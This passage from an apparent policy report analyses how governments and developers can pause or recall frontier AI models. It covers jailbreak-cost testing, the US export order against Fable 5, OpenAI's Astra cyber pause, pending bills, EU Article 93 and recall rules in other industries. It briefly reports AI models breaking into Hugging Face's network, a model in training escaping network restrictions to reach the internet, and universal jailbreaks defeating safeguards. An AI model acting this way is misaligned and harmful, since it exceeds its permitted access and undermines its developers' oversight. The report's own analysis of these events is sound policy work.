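Breaking the most resistant models therefore cost at least 240 times as much as breaking the least resistant. Some of the successful techniques came from public forums and code repositories. FAR.AI says that developers already use defences against every weakness it found. If so, the gap reflects how much each company has invested in safeguards more than technical limits.

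The result for Grok also shows a problem with xAI's limit of 1 in 20 restricted queries. A universal jailbreak gets answers to at least 15 in 20 harmful requests. The two figures come from different sets of questions, so they don't prove that xAI broke its limit, but they show how much staying within such a limit depends on the way people ask.

FAR.AI doesn't certify the two stronger models as secure. It tested a representative set of attacks, and its estimates assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The dollar figures measure how hard it is to find an attack with this toolkit and aren't market prices. The test also doesn't count narrow jailbreaks, so a finding like Amazon's in June wouldn't affect a model's position.

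Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the June order against Fable 5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 but hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weaker models. It published these results on 29 July, four weeks after Fable 5 returned. Fable 5's new classifier may have helped. The government could also argue that a jailbreak matters less on a less capable model, but that argument requires a rule that combines a model's abilities with the strength of its safeguards, and the government had published none.

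### What OpenAI did when Astra reached Critical

The best test of a threshold is what a developer does when a model reaches it. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach High, the lower of the company's cyber thresholds. Safety experts claimed that OpenAI had launched it without the required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods (Fortune, 2026).

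The wording supports both readings. OpenAI unconditionally requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of a High cyber model, but it mentions long-range autonomy in the adjacent description of the risk. A regulator trying to enforce this threshold would have faced the same argument.

On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its coming model, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, though it had not yet confirmed this. It paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

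On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI acted partly because other OpenAI models had broken into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new security standards led to significant costs and research delays. New monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

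OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra to selected customers two days later. It limited the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Only 27 days had passed since it first concluded that Astra might be Critical.

The episode shows that a threshold can change a developer's behaviour, since OpenAI stopped valuable work before it was sure of the rating. But its framework required it to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI continued some Astra training in August where the work met the new security standards. This complied with the framework only if those standards counted as the required safeguards, and OpenAI made that judgement itself.

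OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August. A developer that writes its strictest rules when a model is nearly finished has good reason to choose rules that model can meet.

On 20 September, a model in training got past network restrictions and reached the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, acknowledges that the company's new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". They include a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another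 before public release. OpenAI accepted this delay without a common recall standard, so any estimate of how much such a standard would slow releases has to subtract the delays that developers already choose.

### How developers coordinate

Developers cooperate mainly by sharing information. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, for example, share information about jailbreaks. In June, xAI was still not a member, and its model was the cheapest to break in FAR.AI's test.

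In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed going further. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for developers to coordinate the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match that commitment and that Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

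An embedded evaluator could learn before the public that a model had crossed a threshold, and could check a developer's claim that a jailbreak was minor. How much this would help depends on the evaluator's powers. If the evaluator can only advise, the chief executive still decides. A finding would be much harder to ignore if the evaluator had the right to report it to a regulator or other developers.

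On 29 September President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It includes all five developers in the table of thresholds, so in that respect it is broader than the Forum. But it is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its measures also concern how each company supervises itself, so two companies could both satisfy their auditors while using very different thresholds.

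### Coordinated pausing and competition law

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a stronger form of cooperation in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers, or outside evaluators, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the finding and pause related work.
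4. The developers analyse the capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. Each developer resumes only when it meets certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise a pause. Developers could pause voluntarily, under public pressure. They could sign an agreement to pause. They could all hire the same auditor and agree to pause when any of their models fails the auditor's tests. Or a law could require them to test and pause.

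Under such a scheme, every participating developer would have received OpenAI's finding of 7 August, and any of them building a model with similar cyber abilities would have paused the related work. OpenAI would not have had to fear losing ground to them, which addresses Anthropic's main argument against stopping alone.

A mistaken test result would do more harm, however, because it would delay several companies at once. A developer might also test less thoroughly if a bad result would stop everyone's work. The participants could lose their lead to developers who did not take part.

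Competition law may be the largest obstacle, as Alaga and Schuett acknowledge. US and EU law forbid agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition, and a joint decision to delay new products looks much like one. Good intentions may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that a professional society couldn't defend its ban on competitive bidding for engineering work by arguing that such competition would endanger the public.

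Government encouragement might not solve the problem either. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the same court said that informal approval by officials did not give a price-fixing scheme immunity. Signing a voluntary accord at the White House is therefore unlikely to protect developers that later agree among themselves to hold back their models.

The objection is much weaker against some versions of the scheme than others. Courts have been more accepting of safety standards that are based on objective expert judgement and set through a process that companies can't manipulate to harm their competitors. Developers could share test results and a common severity scale, have an independent auditor apply published criteria, and leave each company to decide alone whether to pause. They would have to avoid discussing launch dates or prices. In the United States, they could ask the Justice Department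 in advance whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. EU law exempts some restrictive agreements that benefit consumers, if the restrictions are necessary and don't eliminate competition.

The legally safest course is for a government to require the pause, because developers would then be obeying the law instead of making a private agreement. The requirement would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary scheme, at least within that government's jurisdiction.

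## Who can order a model withdrawn today?

European Union law written for AI models includes a power to order a pause or a recall, which the European Commission has been able to use since 2 August 2026. No US federal statute expressly authorises an agency to recall an AI model. In June the Commerce Department relied instead on export-control law, which regulates what people in the United States may send or disclose to foreigners.

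### How an export-control letter works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exporting civilian technology that also has military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often does this through public rules. It can also send a single company a private letter, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, telling it that certain exports now need a licence. Rozenshtein explains that the requirement applies at once and that BIS doesn't have to invite public comment first.

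BIS had sent such letters fairly regularly before June. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes how the agency used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers that might be involved in weapons programmes. The June letter followed the same procedure, but it named two products and covered every foreign national. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the letter the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

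Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited. Section 744.22 of the export regulations concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, so it is too narrow for an order that also covered citizens of France and Japan. The other provision, a section of the 2018 Act, is broader. It allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, but it doesn't establish that using a model counts as exporting it.

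Lutnick gave no evidence in the letter, and Anthropic had no formal hearing before it took effect. Such a letter is also difficult to challenge afterwards, because the 2018 Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to sue federal agencies. A challenger can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

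Legion LegalTech, a US company that had built its platform on Anthropic's Fable 5, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that the government had gone beyond what the 2018 Act allows (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026), so the judge never ruled on that argument.

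A letter of this kind can achieve everything the government wants before any court decides whether it was lawful. Anthropic switched the models off within hours, Legion took 11 days to sue, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Cybersecurity News reports that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic fails to meet its commitments or if circumstances change.

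### Why the letter fits a hosted model badly

The order reached foreign nationals inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which also covers source code. A chip engineer who shows restricted designs to a Chinese colleague in California has made a deemed export to China. The rule applies only to a "release", and it is doubtful that Anthropic releases Fable 5 to people by letting them use it.

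Users of a hosted model never see its weights, architecture or source code. According to the Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone is not a release, because it reveals nothing about the technology itself. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. If using a model isn't a release, Commerce had no authority to cut off foreign nationals living in the United States.

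Commerce's best reply is probably that access to a model eventually gives away the technology through distillation, in which someone asks the model an enormous number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the export rules treat a similar problem in ordinary software differently. Engineers can work backwards, slowly and with difficulty, from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, to something like its source code. Harvard Law Review notes that the deemed-export rule nevertheless excludes object code.

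Rozenshtein also raises the possibility of controlling the model's answers instead of the model itself. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some hacking tools. A working exploit that Fable 5 wrote for a foreign user might therefore count as an export. This approach avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But it would justify blocking only dangerous answers, whereas Lutnick's letter covered the whole model, including harmless uses such as help with spreadsheets and French homework.

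The weights are the easiest part of a model to treat as technology. A control on them would not affect ordinary users, because the weights never leave the developer's servers, but it would apply to foreign employees who work with them directly. The Biden administration put model weights on the control list, and the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025. The regulations also exempt software that is already widely available. Anthropic could try to use that exemption for Fable 5, but a developer that publishes its weights would have a much stronger claim to it.

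R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects more generally that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. That seems right for downloaded weights but less so for hosted models, because the developer's servers are a chokepoint. But the developer has no way to sort users by nationality. Greenberg Traurig adds that many users reach a model indirectly, through a sales tool or a company's internal software. To exclude foreign nationals, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of its customers' employees as well as that of its own users.

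Other federal powers don't fill the gap. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most US sanctions, is broader in some ways, and the Treasury has used it to stop Americans from providing certain cloud services to Russia. But Congress has barred the president from using it to restrict "informational materials", a category that arguably includes a model's answers.

### Bills that would create a recall power

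Some developers want Congress to act. Days before the June letter, Dario Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block the deployment of a model if an outside assessment finds its risks unacceptable. Rozenshtein reports that Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Several bills would give the government such powers or extend its existing ones.

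| Bill | Power | What brings a model within it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Commerce may suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | In committee in the House; sponsors are rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Homeland Security may order a slowdown or shutdown | An incident outside structured testing | In committee in the House |
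| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Developers may not deploy a model without complying with an Energy Department evaluation programme | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations | Introduced in 2025; not enacted |
| Remote Access Security Act | Export controls would extend to foreigners using controlled US technology remotely | The technology is already under control | Passed the House in January 2026 |

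The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to a full recall standard. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon in a way that isn't publicly available, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Such a risk is imminent if it is present or impending.

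According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, but would first have to give notice and a chance to fix the fault unless the danger was too imminent. The provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met those conditions.

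A developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal court in Washington. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

Under these rules, a provisional order could still have covered all 18 days of the June suspension without Lutnick making a final finding. He could also have skipped the notice by judging the danger imminent. But he would have had to tell Anthropic what would end the order and connect the jailbreak to a possible disaster on the scale the bill describes. Amazon's report, with its single piece of exploit code, would have been weak evidence for that connection.

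Anthropic's main defence, that weaker models could do the same things, might not have worked either. The bill excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a broadly trained general-purpose model, so answers from GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 wouldn't bring Anthropic within this exclusion. The text leaves room for Anthropic to argue that help which several models offer is still publicly available. If that argument failed, the bill would avoid the moving baseline of the jailbreak scales, because one developer's release would not excuse another's.

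The section would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This appears to ban another letter like the one in June, though an official could describe a new letter as a response to diversion or foreign access and argue that the ban didn't apply.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July in response to a different event, OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In his office's *House AI Kill Switch Bill Unveiled*, Lieu says the government needs "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns in certain emergencies. Companies would have to keep the ability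 to stop their systems and would face penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

The bill might not have applied to the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others, but the breach began in a test of an unreleased model. The bill probably wouldn't have applied to Fable 5 either. It covers a developer that offers a system to others only if the developer earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year, and Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. Unless officials counted successive Claude models as one system, every new model would be exempt just after launch, when people are most likely to discover its faults.

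The Senate bill would apply before a model is released. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a programme that would run for seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Remote Access Security Act would fix part of the June letter's legal basis by extending the law to foreign remote access, but that would not clearly cover a French engineer working in Chicago. The House thought the Act was necessary, which is also some evidence that existing law doesn't cover remote use.

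None of these bills is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Lieu hopes to pass his bill before the current Congress ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan support for rules on frontier models but expects divided government to make their scope and timing uncertain.

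### US states and courts

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is asking a state judge for restrictions that no federal agency has clear power to impose. He sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June under ordinary state law, with claims including deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*). OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction.

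Most of the Florida attorney general's requests concern children and marketing. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists a ban on offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, limits on collecting young children's data, and a ban on misrepresenting the product as safe or human. A much broader request would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent third-party guardrails and approval. Adults could keep using ChatGPT, so this is not a recall. But it could slow releases more than a recall would, because OpenAI can't release a model it isn't allowed to develop.

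To get a temporary injunction in Florida, a plaintiff must show that they have a substantial likelihood of winning, that irreparable harm would occur without the order, that no other remedy is adequate, and that the order would serve the public interest. Uthmeier relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures about its runaway agents and on Altman's calls for the industry to slow down. He wrote in the brief that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026).

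That is good rhetoric but a weaker legal argument. Altman endorsed an industry-wide slowdown, not an order against OpenAI alone. The lawsuit is also mainly about harm to ChatGPT's users, and includes the claim that the chatbot helped a gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in 2025. A judge may find it hard to justify a ban on training new models based on those claims.

According to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and would work with Florida on policies for the whole industry. In late October, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* still described the injunction only as a request. The losing side can appeal immediately to a higher state court.

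California, New York and Illinois have laws specifically for frontier developers, but none appears to let an official withdraw a model. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek fines if they don't. Trahan's office describes New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as closely related to SB 53, and says all three overlap with the FRONTIER Act on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting.

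As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding new duties in that area. On 19 November Trahan released a revised summary under which stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If Congress takes that approach, a state could presumably create its own recall power, and developers might face several different ones.

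### The European Union's Article 93

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a general-purpose AI model's provider (the Act's term for the developer that puts the model on the market) to comply with its basic duties under the Act, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission may do this "where necessary and appropriate".

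Before asking a developer to reduce a model's risks, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU from the most capable models. The clause on recalls has no such condition of its own, so read literally, it lets the Commission order the stronger measure on less evidence. A court would probably reject that reading, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate, and a developer could object that the Commission had skipped a milder remedy.

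The Commission would usually take other steps before ordering a recall. It can first request documents and information, and the European Commission's *Article 91* requires such a request to state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. It can then evaluate the model itself or bring in independent experts. Its AI Office may also open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting any measure. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk during the dialogue, *Article 93* lets the Commission make the offer binding and close the matter. Anthropic's promises of 30 June similarly helped end the US controls, but in the EU the Commission would record such promises in a formal decision.

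The Act's recital 164, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also gives developers the procedural rights in an earlier EU regulation on product safety checks. Under that regulation, an authority must state its exact grounds and normally give a company at least 10 working days to respond before acting. In an urgent case, it can act first and hear the company afterwards. A developer can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it.

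The Commission "requests" these measures, but it can fine developers that refuse. Under Article 101 of the Act, the maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The same limit applies to developers that withhold information or refuse access for an evaluation.

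The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It doesn't appear to have asked any developer to restrict or withdraw a model, so nobody yet knows how much evidence it will want or how long the process will take. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line with the Act.

EU product law distinguishes withdrawing a product, which stops further supply, from recalling it, which applies to copies people already have. A developer does both when it switches off a hosted model, but it can only withdraw an open-weight one.

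### The United Kingdom and China

The UK has no law for recalling a general-purpose model. Its AI Security Institute tests models with developers' agreement and can't block them. Ofcom has stronger powers under the Online Safety Act, but they concern illegal and harmful content on online services. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in serious cases, ask a court to make internet providers block a service. These powers could apply to a chatbot like Grok on X, but probably not to a programming model whose safeguards against hacking have failed.

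China can act more directly. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, let regulators order a company to suspend a service if the company refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious. The Cyberspace Administration can also have foreign services that violate them blocked. The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and focus on content, data and users' rights, not on how much a model would help an attacker.

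### When one country orders a withdrawal and others do not

An order's reach depends largely on where the developer is. The US government can make an American developer switch off a model worldwide because it can threaten the company's staff with prosecution. It did this in June, largely unintentionally, with an order aimed only at foreign nationals. Other governments can do little more than control access to their own markets.

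In an early example, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI at the end of March 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy but kept it available in other countries. The authority published a list of conditions in April, and OpenAI restored the service before the end of the month, after adding privacy notices and an age check. A developer facing an EU order under Article 93 could likewise block its model only in the EU, since it can estimate a user's location much more easily than a user's nationality.

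Blocking by location would protect people in the EU from a model that harms its own users, unless they disguised their location. It would do little against cyberattacks, because someone outside the EU could still use the model to attack a hospital in Lyon, and the hospital's defenders would have lost access to it. A regional recall might therefore leave the region worse off against cyberattacks than no recall.

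A US order is similarly weak against foreign models. The Commerce Department could make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, but not a Chinese developer withdraw Kimi K2.7, which Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities.

Governments could reduce these gaps by sharing the evidence behind an order, so that others could decide whether to follow it. The June letter gave other governments no evidence they could use. France or Japan could see that the models were no longer available, but not what the US government had found, so they had no basis for restricting another model with the same fault.

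## What do recall rules in other industries show?

US regulators have decades of experience with cars, medical devices and aircraft that turn out to be unsafe after sale, and they usually leave the product in use. Their terminology obscures this because they use the word "recall" differently. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, uses it for both removals and corrections, such as a new label or a software fix. Aviation regulators hardly use the word. When the consumer advocate Ralph Nader called for a recall of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used other terms, according to Astvansh, Antia and Tellis's *What Is and Isn't a Product Recall* (2024). By the FDA's definition, Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 would have counted as a recall even if the model had never gone offline.

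### The rules for cars, devices and aircraft

Unlike the June order, the rules for all three products supply every part of a complete recall standard.

| Part | Vehicles | Medical devices | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, or failure to meet a federal safety standard | A risk to health, or a violation of device law | An unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design |
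| Standard of evidence | The manufacturer's own finding, or an agency finding it can defend in court | For an FDA order, a reasonable probability of serious harm or death | An FAA finding, usually published for comment first |
| Decision-maker | Almost always the manufacturer; the agency can order a recall | Almost always the manufacturer; the FDA can order a recall after offering a hearing | The FAA |
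| Deadline | 5 working days to report the defect, then 60 days to notify owners | 10 working days to report a correction or removal | Set in each directive, from before the next flight to several years |
| Scope | Named models and production dates | Named devices, often particular batches | Named aircraft types or serial numbers |
| Condition for ending it | A free repair, a replacement or a refund | The FDA agrees that the manufacturer has made all reasonable efforts | The aircraft complies with the directive |

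A carmaker's deadlines start when it decides that a defect exists, so it can delay them by continuing to investigate. If no repair is ready within 60 days, it must send owners an interim warning and write again later. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can also investigate and push for a recall. The 102 of 891 vehicle recalls that it influenced in 2025 covered about half of the 29.3 million vehicles recalled, according to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026). This may be because carmakers need more pushing when a recall is expensive, or because NHTSA concentrates on the big cases.

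When a medical device's manufacturer won't act, the FDA can first order it to stop distributing the device and to warn users. The FDA then offers a hearing, and can order a recall only after that. This stops supply at once but lets the manufacturer respond before the most disruptive step. The FDA has ordered a device recall only four times since it gained the power in 1990, most recently in 1992, according to *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

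In aviation, the regulator decides when a fix is required. The FAA issues airworthiness directives, binding rules that require owners to fix an unsafe condition by a deadline. Most call for an inspection, a new part, a software update or a change to the flight manual, and the aircraft keeps flying until the deadline. An owner can propose a different repair if it is equally safe.

### What graded classes do

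The FDA sorts device recalls into three classes by how much harm the device could cause. GAO counted 3,934 recalls in fiscal years 2020 through 2024, and manufacturers started all of them voluntarily.

| Class | Danger from using the device | Example | Recalls, 2020–2024 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Heart-pump catheters that pierced the heart wall | 350 (9%) | 70 |
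| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | Joint implants in defective packaging | 3,468 (88%) | 694 |
| III | Harm unlikely | Wrong expiry date on the packaging | 116 (3%) | 23 |

The number of medical device recalls varies from year to year. Class II recalls fell from 1,100 in fiscal 2018 to 782 in fiscal 2022, while Class III recalls barely changed, from 45 to 44, according to *FDA Class I device recall events ticked up* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. RAPS's *FDA sees uptick in class I recalls in 2025* (2026) reports that an FDA official told a 2026 conference that Class I recalls, the most serious kind, had risen 232% between 2020 and 2025.

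The class of an FDA recall doesn't determine the remedy. In 2022 the FDA warned hospitals that a silicone breathing tube could block a patient's airway. Two days later the manufacturer sent customers new advice on what to do if that happened. The FDA put the recall in Class I, its most serious category, yet the tubes stayed in use. The company didn't tell customers to remove them until July 2024, after 77 complaints about problems ranging from weak breathing to death.

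Because a recall's class doesn't dictate its remedy, hospitals can keep using a device that patients need while the manufacturer corrects it. But the breathing tube stayed in use for about two years after the FDA recognised the danger. When a manufacturer starts a recall itself, the FDA can recommend a better plan but can't impose one. GAO urged the health department to consider whether the FDA needs more authority.

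The FDA also assigns the class after the manufacturer has begun the recall, on average 32 business days later for Class I recalls in 2024. The draft severity scales for jailbreaks could likewise guide how closely a regulator should watch a repair already under way.

Few vehicle recalls take cars off the road, though these recalls are not divided into classes. For the worst faults, manufacturers tell owners not to drive the vehicle, or to park it outside and away from buildings. From 2021 to 2025, such warnings covered at most 9.5 million of the 153 million vehicles recalled, or about 6%. Many of the rest needed no visit to a garage. In 2024, manufacturers used wireless software updates to repair all or part of the fault in 6.8 million recalled vehicles, three quarters of them Teslas.

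### Two groundings of the Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people. Flight-control software had acted on a faulty sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that only required airlines to add instructions to the flight manual. In an internal analysis that December, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

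An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the model on 11 March, Europe on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. On 11 March, the FAA had still expected to require a software fix by April, but it kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months, until November 2020. By then it also required rerouted wiring, a sensor test and new pilot training, because the review had found problems beyond the original fault.

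The FAA grounded part of the MAX fleet again in January 2024, after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. It approved an inspection procedure after 18 days, and each aircraft could return to service once it passed. The agency used much the same power in both cases. The second grounding was shorter because mechanics could meet the condition for return in about a day, whereas in 2019 Boeing had to redesign a system and convince regulators who no longer trusted its first account. A short grounding can still be followed by a longer slowdown, since the FAA also barred Boeing from increasing MAX production for well over a year.

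The FAA's response in November 2018 shows the risk of always starting with a milder measure. The agency chose a correction that relied on pilots to manage the fault, even though its own analysis had given it a reason to go further. The second crash showed that the correction wasn't enough.

### Recalls and later product launches

The best evidence on whether recalls delay new products comes from medical devices. *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response* (Ball, Macher and Stern, 2019) matched FDA records of recalls from 2003 to 2015, excluding Class III recalls, with applications to sell new devices. The data contained 16,456 applications for incremental innovations (devices similar to ones already on sale) but only 191 for major innovations, which usually need clinical trials.

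They measured T, the number of days between one application by a company and its next, and related it to recalls in the previous 24 months. In simplified form, their model is

log(T) = β₀ + β₁ log(own recalls) + β₂ log(competitors' recalls) + controls + error

The controls account for lasting differences between companies and products, differences between years, and the number of recent applications by each company and its competitors. For incremental innovations, β₁ was 0.179, so doubling a company's own recalls was associated with a wait about 13% longer (2 to the power 0.179 is 1.13). The coefficient for competitors' recalls was −0.245, so doubling those was associated with a wait about 16% shorter.

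The average company in this sample waited 160 days between applications. A one-standard-deviation increase in its own recalls, which is a large change, added 75 days to that wait. The same increase in competitors' recalls shortened it by 42 days. The effects weren't statistically significant for major innovations as a whole. A company that had recalled the same type of product did appear to face a very long delay, but that estimate is based on few applications and very unevenly distributed recalls.

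The size of the effect is uncertain even for incremental devices. The 2019 draft estimated that a single recall of the same type of product delayed the next application by 197 days. A later version, *Product Recalls and New Product Development*, puts that delay at up to 43 days. The two figures may not cover the same recalls, but the lower one is safer to use. In the later version, only publicly traded companies and those with a broad range of products sped up after competitors' recalls.

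Recalls may not have caused all of the delay. Deteriorating engineering at a company could cause both more recalls and slower launches, and the controls remove only differences that stay constant. Ball and colleagues tested whether recent applications led to recalls, which would reverse cause and effect, and found no sign of it. In the later version, they also found no link between how long companies waited after a recall and the quality of their next products. They concluded that the delays probably came more from recalls distracting staff than from companies learning to build safer devices.

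Drug companies respond differently. *Find and Replace* (Krieger, Li and Thakor, 2021) studied FDA safety warnings about approved drugs, which reduce a company's revenue even when the drug stays on sale. It compared companies that received warnings with other listed drug companies over a three-year window around each warning. The affected companies raised research spending, as a share of their assets, by 21%. They didn't start significantly more projects of their own, but their chance of buying a drug from another company rose by 8 percentage points. They usually looked for replacements in the same field, where they already had factories and sales staff.

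Competitors that were developing drugs in that field but had none on sale pulled back. They started fewer projects and abandoned more of them, whereas device companies sped up when a competitor had a recall. Krieger and colleagues explain the retreat with a simple condition. A competitor continues with a project only if

l × (V − δ) − R > 0

Here l is the chance of approval, V the profit from an approved drug, δ the cost of building factories and a sales force, and R the remaining cost of research. A safety warning makes customers doubt every new drug in the field, which lowers V and can make the expression negative. A device recall seems more often to make customers doubt one manufacturer, so its competitors can win more sales.

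Either response is possible with AI models. Other developers have a reason to launch sooner if customers blame a jailbreak on one developer's poor safeguards, but every developer's expected profit falls if customers think any model could suddenly become unavailable. The reactions of investors and business customers to the June order were closer to the drug case, since many worried about American models in general.

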